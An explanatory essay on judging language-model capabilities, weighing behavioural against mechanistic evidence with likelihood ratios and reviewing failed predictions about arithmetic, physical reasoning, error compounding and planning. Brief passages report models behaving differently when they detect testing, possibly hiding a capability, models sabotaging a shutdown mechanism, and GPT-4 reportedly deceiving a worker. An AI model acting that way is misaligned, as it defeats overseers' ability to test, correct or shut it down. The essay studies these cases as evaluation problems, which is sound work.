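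For each case, a model had to give sixteen separate outputs, of which three were estimates of how likely something was and thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might have to decide whether the probability was above one third, whether to accept a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, or whether to say yes when missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Someone who cared only about the average result would say yes to all three at the same probabilities.

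Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen outputs for a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $a_j = 1$ means yes and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the question and stay the same for every case, so only $z$ can account for differences between one patient and another. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief must always make a yes more likely. These restrictions matter, since with enough freedom a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

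After fitting the constants on some cases, the researchers took new ones, estimated $z$ from the model's probability estimates alone and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability estimates. For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning they put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for less capable models were much less accurate. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when the researchers had fitted the constants on other areas and wordings. Weaker models often gave different answers to equivalent problems, for instance by needing a higher $z$ to accept a bet.

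Behavioural evidence can therefore distinguish between models that all fit the description "next-token predictor". However, Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about unknowns with two possible values, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. Concordance also does not measure accuracy, so a model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease could score very well.

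### When tested behaviour doesn't carry over

The main objection to judging by behaviour is that a model may behave differently outside the test. Turing gave an extreme case. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. Language models are far more regular, but their behaviour does shift with the setting. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then offered them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices often changed.

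Differences can also arise within a single case. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of thought about the same case and then asked for a probability. Typically, about half the variation in the answers depended on which chain of thought came before.

The natural reply is to test more widely. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation. They also want what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Turing's examiner did something similar when he brought up Christmas. Block's machine would pass all of these tests for an hour, but nobody could build it.

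The objection also weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that reliably does something under test can do it, whatever it does elsewhere. The objection is a bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to conclude that a model *can't* do something, or that it will keep working in every situation its users put it in.

More tests help only slowly with rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal no failure is

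$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on one in every 10,000 inputs, a thousand tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones users will send, which an evaluator often can't guarantee.

Varying the tests may not help at all if the model can recognise them as tests. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may change their behaviour when they detect that someone is observing them. An evaluator can change the prompts, tools and stakes, but if every version contains some sign that it is a test, the results provide little evidence of how the model behaves without that sign. A model could therefore hide a capability in every test.

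Anyone who could read Turing's program could have worked out its next reply. We can do the same with a language model by carrying out the calculations that its weights specify, but that is just running it on one more input. To learn how it behaves on inputs we haven't tried, we would need a description much simpler than the computation itself, like the rule about repeated names that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

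## The case for weighing both by how well they discriminate

Neither of these cases gives one kind of evidence a permanent advantage. Knowing how a model computes its answers can show where it will fail before any test does, but reliable success refutes any argument that it can't do the task. A third view is that evaluators should stop ranking the two kinds and weigh each piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on the evaluator's opinion:

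$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

Here $C$ means that the model has the capability, $\neg C$ means that it lacks it, and $E$ is the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning the evaluator's odds before seeing the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented for illustration.

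### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some capability, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A capable model would pass the test 90% of the time. But the test is a few years old and its questions may have leaked into the training data, so the evaluator guesses that an incapable model would pass 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A pass therefore changes the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance, so the model probably still lacks the capability.

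Now suppose the evaluator writes fresh questions, and an incapable model would pass only 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90, and a pass changes the odds to 90 to 9, a probability of about 91%. Capable models do equally well on both tests, so the whole difference comes from how often incapable ones pass, which a published score usually doesn't show.

Passing a second test multiplies the odds again, but only if the two tests don't share a weakness. If two old tests leaked together, a model that memorised one has probably memorised the other, so passing the second adds little evidence.

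The ratio also depends on exactly which capability the evaluator is judging. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the time up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. They use the example to ask whether understanding consists in performance or in what is inside a system, but an evaluator can also use it to distinguish two capabilities. The 83% is good evidence that the first program can handle times like those in the test, but almost no evidence that it can handle a time missing from its table.

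### What a failure is worth

Suppose the evaluator thinks another model is as likely to have a capability as not. An incapable model would fail the test 99% of the time. The evaluator has tried several prompts and left plenty of room for a chain of thought, so a capable model would fail only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, and the probability that it has the capability drops from 50% to about 9%.

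A capable model might fail 60% of the time when given one hasty prompt and no room to reason. The ratio is then about 0.61, and the probability that the model has the capability is still about 38% after a failure, so an evaluator who concluded that it lacked the capability would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers'. The tutor reasonably wonders whether she cheated or memorised questions the tutor reuses. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning, but they think a failure justifies concluding that an ability is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having the ability. For example, a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" may have received the word as three tokens, without direct access to its letters. The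 odds calculation makes this a matter of degree. A good alternative explanation weakens the evidence from a failure, but the failure is still evidence against the ability as long as incapable models fail more often than capable ones.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without the relevant competence, but seldom that it failed despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call it *auxiliary oversight* to assume that a failure always shows that the model lacks the ability.

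One of their examples comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether models can distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They could ask a model which sentence was better or compare the probabilities it gave to each. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because judging grammar explicitly is a further task that some models do poorly. In another case, researchers had found that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in heavily nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

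Researchers can disagree about what counts as a further task. Webb and colleagues reported that models could match average people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The two groups disagree about how often a model that was good at analogies would fail the shuffled version. An evaluator could learn more by giving the models the tool and checking whether they still fail.

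### Facts that every language model shares

The same calculation applies to mechanistic evidence. The fact that a model predicts tokens has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as the baseball and baking models showed, so it barely changes the odds.

Models can share much more than this and still differ. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on cases like "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Every copy had the same architecture, training objective and training data, so nobody could have used these to identify the better ones. The standard test was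 hardly more useful, which shows that behavioural evidence can also fail to discriminate.

A fact about a whole class of models can still shape the prior. Suppose a theorem implies that no network of a certain design can do a task, and an evaluator is 80% sure that the model under test meets the theorem's assumptions. If the model doesn't meet them, the evaluator thinks it has a 50% chance of being capable. The prior is then 20% of 50%, or 10%. If the model passes the fresh test from the earlier example, the probability that it is capable rises to about 91%. The evaluator's confidence that the model meets the theorem's assumptions falls from 80% to about 8%, although the theorem itself is still true.

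Measured internals can discriminate better, because they vary from model to model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training examples fitted two rules. A network could accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or it could also require the brackets to nest properly. Either rule gave perfect results on strings like those in training, and every network scored at least 99% on them. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest properly. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings, others rejected most of them, and 18 went by the first bracket alone.

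Using only the familiar strings, Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention heads, the components that control what a network draws on from elsewhere in its input. Some heads tracked where the nesting had gone wrong. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that did so had no such head. If half of the 180 had rejected most of these strings (an illustrative figure), finding such a head would have a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of rejection, while a network without one would still have about a 25% chance of rejecting most of them.

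Facts about design and training also discriminated between networks that differed in them. No network with a single layer learned the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues predicted the behaviour of networks they had set aside, they put 95% of pairs in the right order using the number of layers and other settings, compared with 85% using the heads. But the settings were no longer a useful guide for networks with a combination of settings that the researchers hadn't used to make the predictions.

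Li and colleagues could count how often the heads and the behaviour occurred together because they had trained hundreds of tiny networks on a task with known rules. An evaluator with one large model usually can't make such a count. The circuit for repeated names was found in GPT-2 Small, and even if that finding is reliable, the evaluator has to judge its likelihood ratio for some wider ability. The circuit is still better evidence about GPT-2 Small than any fact true of all language models.

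### Rushing's argument

Some researchers would let mechanistic understanding overrule behavioural evidence. Their rule, as Rushing (2024) reconstructs it in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, is that behaviour is no evidence that an AI system has a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. The reason might be that its words are connected to things in the world, as Bender and Koller require, or that it uses the right kind of symbolic representation, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires.

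The rule against inferring abilities from behaviour has a good motive. People readily see minds in machines, and they grew attached even to Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. Marcus's example is a program that learned to play the video game Breakout and seemed to realise that the best technique was digging a tunnel through the wall. Similar programs did badly when researchers changed the game slightly, and Marcus concluded that the program had no idea what a wall was. Later, testers reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but Melanie Mitchell pointed out that people had prompted it heavily. The rule would have prevented both mistakes, and it might save safety researchers from worrying about harmless systems.

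Rushing's objection is that the rule has an absurd consequence. Let $C$ be the ability, $E$ success on the test and $A$ the theoretical feature. Rushing attributes four commitments to the rule's defenders:

- $P(C\mid E) = P(C)$, so success by itself is no evidence of the ability.
- $P(C\mid E,A) > P(C\mid A)$, so success is evidence once we know that the feature is present.
- $P(C\mid \neg E,\neg A) < P(C\mid \neg A)$, so failure counts against a system that lacks the feature.
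- $P(C\mid E,A) > P(C\mid E)$, so the feature makes a success more convincing.

Together, these imply that

$$P(A\mid \neg E) > P(A\mid E).$$

In other words, a system that fails is more likely to have the feature than one that succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of the ability is 40%. After a success, it is 80% with the feature and 20% without it. After a failure, it is 60% with the feature and 10% without it. The first commitment requires the overall probability to stay at 40% after either result. This is possible only if the feature's probability is one third after a success and 60% after a failure, which makes the feature more probable when the system fails. Rushing points out that, by this reasoning, a rubbish bin's failure to answer our questions should make us more confident that it has grounded symbols.

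A defender could escape this argument by being certain that language models lack the feature and that the ability requires it. The prior odds would then be zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio would leave them at zero, so no test could ever show this defender that they were wrong.

Rushing also rejects a milder rule, on which behaviour is very weak evidence until we understand the mechanism. Rushing argues that if success barely raises the probability of the ability, the same absurd result usually follows, unless we assume that success was almost certain all along. This argument is less convincing, because it measures evidence by how many percentage points it adds. If a sceptic gives an ability a prior of 0.1%, and a capable model is ten times as likely to pass a test as an incapable one, a pass should bring the sceptic to about 1%. That rise of less than one percentage point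 is consistent with thinking that success makes the feature more likely too. Three independent passes of the same strength would bring the sceptic to about 50%, so even a very sceptical starting point is no reason to ignore behaviour.

Rushing instead recommends judging behaviour by our best causal theories of how a system could have produced it, and revising those theories when the behaviour surprises us. The evaluator in the theorem example did both.

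Millière and Rathkopf describe a related mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. An unfamiliar process should lower the odds that a model has an ability only if the process is more common among models that lack the ability. This is true of a table of memorised sums, but not of a strange algorithm that adds any two numbers. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since these are the only undisputed examples, but they want human abilities to guide the search rather than set the requirements.

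They also cite a case in which an ability was visible in a network's internals before it showed in the scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Before its scores on new problems rose, the network had formed a circuit that worked for any numbers, but answers it had memorised earlier were still interfering with its results.

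### Grading evidence by kind

Several recent proposals sort evidence into levels. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence of behaviour, of encoded information and of causal use of that information, and they consider the last the strongest. But their literature survey found that behavioural evidence dominates for every ability they examined. For agents, which are models that act through tools, they found almost no evidence of the other two kinds. Anyone who insisted on causal evidence could therefore say very little about what agents can do.

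Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, grade findings about a model's internals on the causal ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

- On the lowest rung, researchers find activations that correlate with refusal. They may conclude that refusal can be read off those activations, but not that the model computes it there.
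- On the middle rung, they alter the activations and the model refuses more or less often. This supports a causal claim for the conditions they tested, but perhaps not for a new trick that gets the model to comply.
- The top rung concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it in fact fulfilled.

Someone explaining a model shouldn't use evidence from one rung to justify a claim on the rung above, but an evaluator may only need to predict what the model will do. In the brackets experiment, Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in networks with the more common type of nesting head, and those networks became better at rejecting badly nested strings. The heads had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it. They explained the behaviour poorly but were still good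 evidence for it, at least among networks like those in the experiment.

A causal finding can also fail to discriminate between hypotheses. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", with a single neuron controlling the choice of the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron may be responding to the profession or to the sex. It behaves the same under either hypothesis until someone tests a sentence about a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore want claims about internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures nobody has seen yet.

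Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, explicitly decline to rank their three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given set-up, functional evidence shows what effects that behaviour has, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why it happens. Which level a researcher needs depends on the claim, and how much evidence is enough depends partly on how serious each kind of error would be.

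In one of their cases, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Some researchers took this as a sign of self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their tasks. The sabotage was weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation, because a model with no such drive might well have done the same. But it was strong evidence that the models *could* disable the mechanism, because a model without that capability would rarely have managed it.

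Gupta and colleagues also show how to measure the part of the likelihood ratio that evaluators most often have to guess. They took two deception probes that other researchers had trained and gave them only honest material, including sarcasm, a game of deliberately wrong answers, and a translation of somebody else's lie. The probes often classified this material as deceptive. An evaluator can check a capability test in the same way, by giving it to models that almost certainly lack the capability, such as models whose training data left out the subject. Their pass rate estimates the figure assumed in the worked examples, which was 30% for the old test and 1% for the fresh one.

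## Predictions drawn from "it only predicts the next word"

If "it predicts the next token" describes models with and without an ability equally well, nobody should be able to use it to predict which tasks a model will fail. People have tried since at least 2019, and some of their predictions were specific enough to check against later models' performance.

Many other claims were not testable. The Argument quotes Harper's statement that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". No completed task could refute this, because Harper could always reply that the model had managed without understanding. Gary Marcus made both kinds of claim in one passage about GPT-2. He wrote that it had no idea what it was talking about, which nobody can test directly, and that it couldn't follow a simple sequence of events, which anyone can test by describing some events and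 asking what happens next. We can use only the testable claims to judge how well this kind of reasoning predicts what models can do.

### Simple sums and an angry bear

The appendix to Bender and Koller's octopus paper comes close to specifying a test that a system trained on text must fail, though the octopus argument itself does not specify one. In December 2019 they gave a version of GPT-2 the opening of a story in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks a survivalist for advice. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, the advice is to place the sticks over his head, and his heart will stop. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks, but not what the words mean.

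Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other began a story. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". Because it covered "any pure LM", the claim was also a prediction about models that nobody had built yet. They saw arithmetic as another thing outside language that words have to connect to.

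The prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 that May. It was over a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, and it was a pure language model, trained only to predict text. With some worked examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, and about 80% of the three-digit ones. It probably hadn't memorised the three-digit answers, because OpenAI searched the training data for those problems and found fewer than 1% of them. GPT-3 was still far from having a general method, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, but Bender and Koller's example was a single-digit addition, three plus five.

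Their test was weak evidence even about GPT-2. In one continuation, a character answers "seven" and another says "Right". A base model that produces this may be writing a story about people who are bad at sums, so by Harding and Sharadin's standard it isn't clear that the output was directed at adding. Bender and Koller themselves noticed how much the framing mattered. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, he told Robinson to hug the bear and die. GPT-2 probably was bad at arithmetic, but five continuations of one prompt could not establish that, let alone anything about larger models.

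The bear question was a poor test for a different reason. Bender and Koller wanted to know whether a model could devise something new. A commercial model in 2026 will readily tell Robinson to back away slowly and look as large as he can, but that advice is common on the web, so the answer is weak evidence that the model could devise it.

The post *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning* describes giving GPT-3 the questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. GPT-3 handled all of them well. According to the post, Gwern had already reached the same result more thoroughly in *GPT 3*, a long record of experiments with the model. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail. The full results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) were 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, from 157 tests covering about 80 different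 examples.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took six of the questions that GPT-3 had failed and put them to an improved version. It answered four correctly and gave a questionable answer to a fifth. In *My Bet*, Alexander says he also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's published examples. That was a sensible precaution, but retesting only failures could exaggerate the improvement. GPT-3 picks its tokens partly at random and had passed nearly half of the original tests, so even an unimproved model might have got some of the six right on a second attempt. Rerunning all 157 tests would have measured the improvement more fairly. Still, the result counts heavily against treating those failures as proof that more training on text would never help.

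### The object on the table

LeCun's best-known prediction, made in a 2022 interview, was that no machine trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said this was obvious, but he believed that no text in the world explains it. His argument didn't rely on the phrase "just statistics", which he thought was pointless to argue about because intelligence might itself be a particular kind of statistics.

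This is an unusually good prediction because it specifies a task and covers every text-trained system of any size. It failed quickly when GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered the question correctly. Most of GPT-4's training data dated from before the interview, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from LeCun.

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but he was wrong to infer that a model could not work it out from other text. People have written a great deal about drinks on trays, luggage on trolleys and plates on the tables of rolling ships. To predict all of this well, a model needs some general grasp of what happens to things that rest on other things, and it can apply that to a pushed table.

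A defender of LeCun could point out that OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, so it may have learned some physics from pictures. One correct answer is also weak evidence of a general understanding of the physical world. LeCun's example was a bad one, but the weakness he had in mind was partly real. Models of that generation often got the relevant facts about individual objects right but failed to combine them when working out where to put things in a simulated environment.

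By 2024, LeCun was arguing from quantities of data. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in around $10^{15}$ bytes. He compares this with about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which is a fiftieth as much but would take a person 170,000 years to read. He concludes that we learn most of what we know by observing and interacting with the world.

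That may well be true of children. But most of what the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next, while people write down what they find worth recording. Text with a fiftieth of the bytes could therefore hold much more than a fiftieth of the useful knowledge. The comparison also doesn't identify any question that a model trained on text will get wrong, which is the main reason it is harder to refute than the table example.

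For years, LeCun had promoted self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data, and he expected it to succeed first with video. He told Manyika he was surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text" (LeCun and Manyika). He had been right about the method but had underestimated what a system could learn from text by using it.

### Errors that compound

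LeCun's other argument concerns how models write. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n,$$

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the slide on which he presented this, which includes the condition "assuming independence of errors" and the verdict "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In posts about the argument, he accepted that training could make $e$ smaller, but insisted that it could not remove the problem. For that, developers would have to stop models from writing one token at a time.

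If 1% of tokens are fatal, the chance of a correct answer of 1,000 tokens is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how long an answer can be before its chance of being correct falls to a half. The length is roughly $\log 2/e$, which is about 70 tokens when $e$ is 1% and 700 when it is 0.1%. Either figure would rule out long pieces of work.

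The algebra is right, but Miranda points out that it needs three assumptions. The error rate must be the same at every position, errors must be independent of each other, and no error can ever be put right. Suppose instead that the model still makes a mistake on 1% of tokens, but catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes. Only one token in 10,000 now does lasting damage, and the chance of a correct answer is

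$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

The model is as error-prone as before, and only the assumption about repair has changed.

A model that writes token by token can still correct its mistakes. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a model carries no hidden state from one step to the next. It has only the text so far, which includes its own mistakes, so it can detect one and write a correction. A model that runs the code it has written can also use error messages to find mistakes, as Claude did when the modified game crashed. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that in the 2024 interview, where Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself, LeCun admitted that the independence of errors was a strong assumption.

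Repairing 99% of mistakes only postpones the decline, since after 100,000 tokens the chance of a correct answer would again be about 0.00005. The picture is different if the model always has some chance of getting back on track. Miranda suggests treating it as moving between two states, on track and off track. If $a$ is the chance of going off track at each step and $r$ is the chance of getting back on, a model that starts on track is still on track after $n$ steps with probability

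$$\frac{r}{a+r} + \frac{a}{a+r}\,(1-a-r)^n.$$

The second term disappears as $n$ grows, but the first does not depend on $n$. With $a = 0.01$ and $r = 0.5$, the probability settles at about 98%. The formula suits tasks where only the final state matters, such as writing a program that has to work in the end, but not tasks where a single mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, is irreversible.

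Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems, but some evidence was already available. If $e$ is constant, a model that writes more before it answers should be right less often. In 2024 OpenAI found the opposite with o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The model's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as OpenAI let it reason for up to a hundred times longer.

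Tests of long tasks show the same failure of the formula. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The best models of 2020 could manage tasks of a few seconds, and those of 2024 tasks of almost an hour. In late 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate, the second figure should have been

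$$289 \text{ minutes} \times \frac{\log 0.8}{\log 0.5} \approx 93 \text{ minutes}.$$

So the model did worse on short tasks than its results on long ones would imply if its error rate per step were constant. This suggests its failures depended a good deal on what the task was, not only on the number of steps. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

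LeCun's formula described earlier models fairly well. Before about 2023, chains of reasoning tended to go wrong quickly because each step was too unreliable. But the claim that nobody could fix this without a major redesign was wrong. Developers fixed much of it with more training and tools, in models that still write one token at a time.

### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in a 2024 position paper that language models can't plan, though they can help other programs plan. He reasoned that a model uses about the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, so it can't be searching for a plan and must be retrieving something like the plans it has read. This argument combines a claim about training with one about architecture, and Kambhampati's group had unusually good tests to support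 it.

Their benchmark, PlanBench, gives a model a starting situation, a list of permitted actions and a goal. In Blocksworld, for instance, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A program then checks whether the plan works, so the model gets credit for any valid plan. The group also made a "mystery" version, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words but leaves the logic unchanged. A system that really searched for a plan should do almost equally well on both versions.

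In the group's 2023 tests, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems but fewer than 5% of the mystery ones, which is good evidence that it relied heavily on familiar words. In September 2024 the group tested an early version of o1, which solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the mystery ones. Its score fell to about 24% on larger problems that needed at least twenty moves. The retrieval theory explained GPT-4's results well, but it could not easily explain how o1 solved about half of the mystery problems, whose vocabulary was chosen to make retrieval useless.

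Later models did better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compared several with LAMA, a conventional planning program, on problems that included Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. Disguising the words still lowered the models' scores, but by less than in earlier tests.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them with disguised vocabulary. Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's smaller models, solved 97% on average without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself. But when a group of agents turned each problem into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems, so that a conventional planner could work on it, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth.

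Kambhampati could fairly cite the GPT-5.4 result as support, because he had recommended pairing language models with outside programs that check or solve. But Gemini-3-flash also writes one token at a time, and the same arrangement improved its average by only 0.1 points. An evaluator who knew only that both models predict tokens would have had no reason to expect either result. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged about 77% on its own, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the four sets, so its score on one set would have been a poor predictor of its score on another.

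These problems are also much tidier than the ones people face. They state every relevant fact. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) criticises their language as simplistic and unrealistic, and adds further constraints in English. A high score on PlanBench shows that a model can plan in a small world with explicit rules, but it is weaker evidence that the model could organise a conference, where much of the difficulty is finding out what the constraints are.

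### "Those are different systems"

Sceptics can reasonably reply to much of this that they were describing models trained only to predict text, which answered straight away. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of thought. If today's systems succeed, that might even vindicate the sceptics, who had said that more was needed.

The reply works best for planning. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 without extended reasoning, and it did fail. When o1 succeeded, the group described it as a "large reasoning model", a different kind of system. We can therefore keep the narrower claim that a language model plans badly when it answers without working through the problem. But that claim covers only one way of using a model, so it gives an evaluator no reason to expect failure from a system that does work through the problem.

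That argument doesn't help with three plus five, because GPT-3 had none of the additions. It does little for the table example either. LeCun had said that a machine trained on text would never learn the answer, however powerful it was, and neither a chain of thought nor a reward for good answers lets a model see a table. He also said that better training could not solve the problem of compounding errors. Reinforcement learning is better training, and a model trained this way still writes one token at a time.

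The reply also makes future claims harder to test. In a 2026 talk, LeCun called the idea that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He doesn't count a system that searches among candidate answers as a pure language model, so he could say his prediction had held even if such a system reached human level. For the prediction to be useful to an evaluator, he would have to specify in advance which additions turn a language model into something else.

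### "They are still unreliable"

Marcus offers a different defence. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he recalls telling an interviewer in December 2022 that ChatGPT was unreliable, made things up, and didn't understand the physical or psychological world. He writes that thousands of people have since told him scaling would solve these problems, and that it hasn't.

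He is right about unreliability. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that it would fail one in five tasks of under half an hour, a rate few employers would accept from a person. Users also report unreliability. The reader of The Argument's column who insisted that all models are next-token predictors had asked Claude to add a major feature to a program. The reader spotted several bugs immediately, took far longer to find the subtler ones, and judged that using Claude had been at best no better than doing the work by hand.

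This reply matters because reliability is part of having a capability. But the original arguments predicted that models could not do the task at all, which is a much stronger claim than that they will make mistakes. If predicting tokens made addition impossible, GPT-3 would not have got every two-digit sum right. The remaining question is how often models fail, and we have to count failures to answer it, because we can't work out the rate from the training objective.

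The objective may not explain the mistakes either. Training a model to continue text plausibly can encourage it to make up answers when it lacks the right one, so hallucination was a good prediction. But error rates on particular tasks have fallen greatly, even though the models still predict tokens.

### Counting only the famous failures

These four cases are a biased sample. They are famous because the predictions failed, and people enjoy repeating a confident expert's mistake. When someone correctly predicts that a model can't do something, people rarely talk about it.

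Suppose experts make 100 predictions that AI models can't do something, and 30 turn out wrong. If writers cover 60% of the wrong predictions but only 10% of the right ones, a reader will come across 18 wrong predictions and 7 right ones. The experts will seem to be wrong 72% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

The imbalance grows with time. No number of failures can prove that models will never do a task, so a correct claim of this kind is never finally confirmed. A future model may refute some claims that look sound today. Modest predictions that held, such as Marcus's warning in 2022 that models would keep making things up, are also easy to forget.

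Collecting claims before anyone knows the result would be fairer than choosing them with hindsight. A writer whose article appears on Portside comes closer to this by bookmarking confident statements that language models can't do some complex reasoning task. The writer found that, "reasonably often", GPT-4 or one of its main competitors could do the task after all, and that the sceptics' record was "decidedly mixed". This isn't a failure rate, though, and someone who bookmarks only the most confident statements will probably collect more than the usual share of wrong ones.

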